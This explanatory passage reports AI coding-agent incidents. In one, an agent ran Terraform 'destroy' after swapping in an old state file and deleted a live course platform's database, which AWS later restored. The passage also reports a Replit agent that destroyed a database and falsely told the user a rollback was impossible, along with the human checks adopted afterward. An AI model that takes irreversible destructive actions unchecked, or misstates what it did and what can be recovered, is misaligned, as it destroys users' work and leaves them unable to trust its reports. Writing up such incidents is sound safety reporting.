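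The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the servers and database of a live course platform. It then ran Terraform's "destroy" command to remove the duplicates, and Terraform deleted the platform. The database held two and a half years of student work, including more than 1.9 million rows of answers, and its automatic backups were lost with it.

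Fortune (2026) traced the accident to the set-up mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands unchecked. The agent had also advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he declined in order to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

In this incident, an agent acted on a mistaken view of the state. The old file correctly listed the live platform, and the mistake was to treat that list as a list of duplicates. Nobody examined the model's internal representations, so we can't tell whether they distinguished the live platform from duplicates or aliased the two.

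The loss also turned out to be reversible. AWS staff found a copy of the database that was not visible in Grigorev's own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev and the agent could not have recovered the data without calling AWS, so how reversible the loss was depends on whether AWS's actions are counted.

In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit destroyed a database and wrongly described the loss as permanent. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* quotes the user, Jason Lemkin, who wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked.

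Grigorev now tests directly whether a lost database could be restored. Every night, an automated process builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query to check that the data can be read. He also reviews every Terraform plan himself and runs any destructive command by hand.
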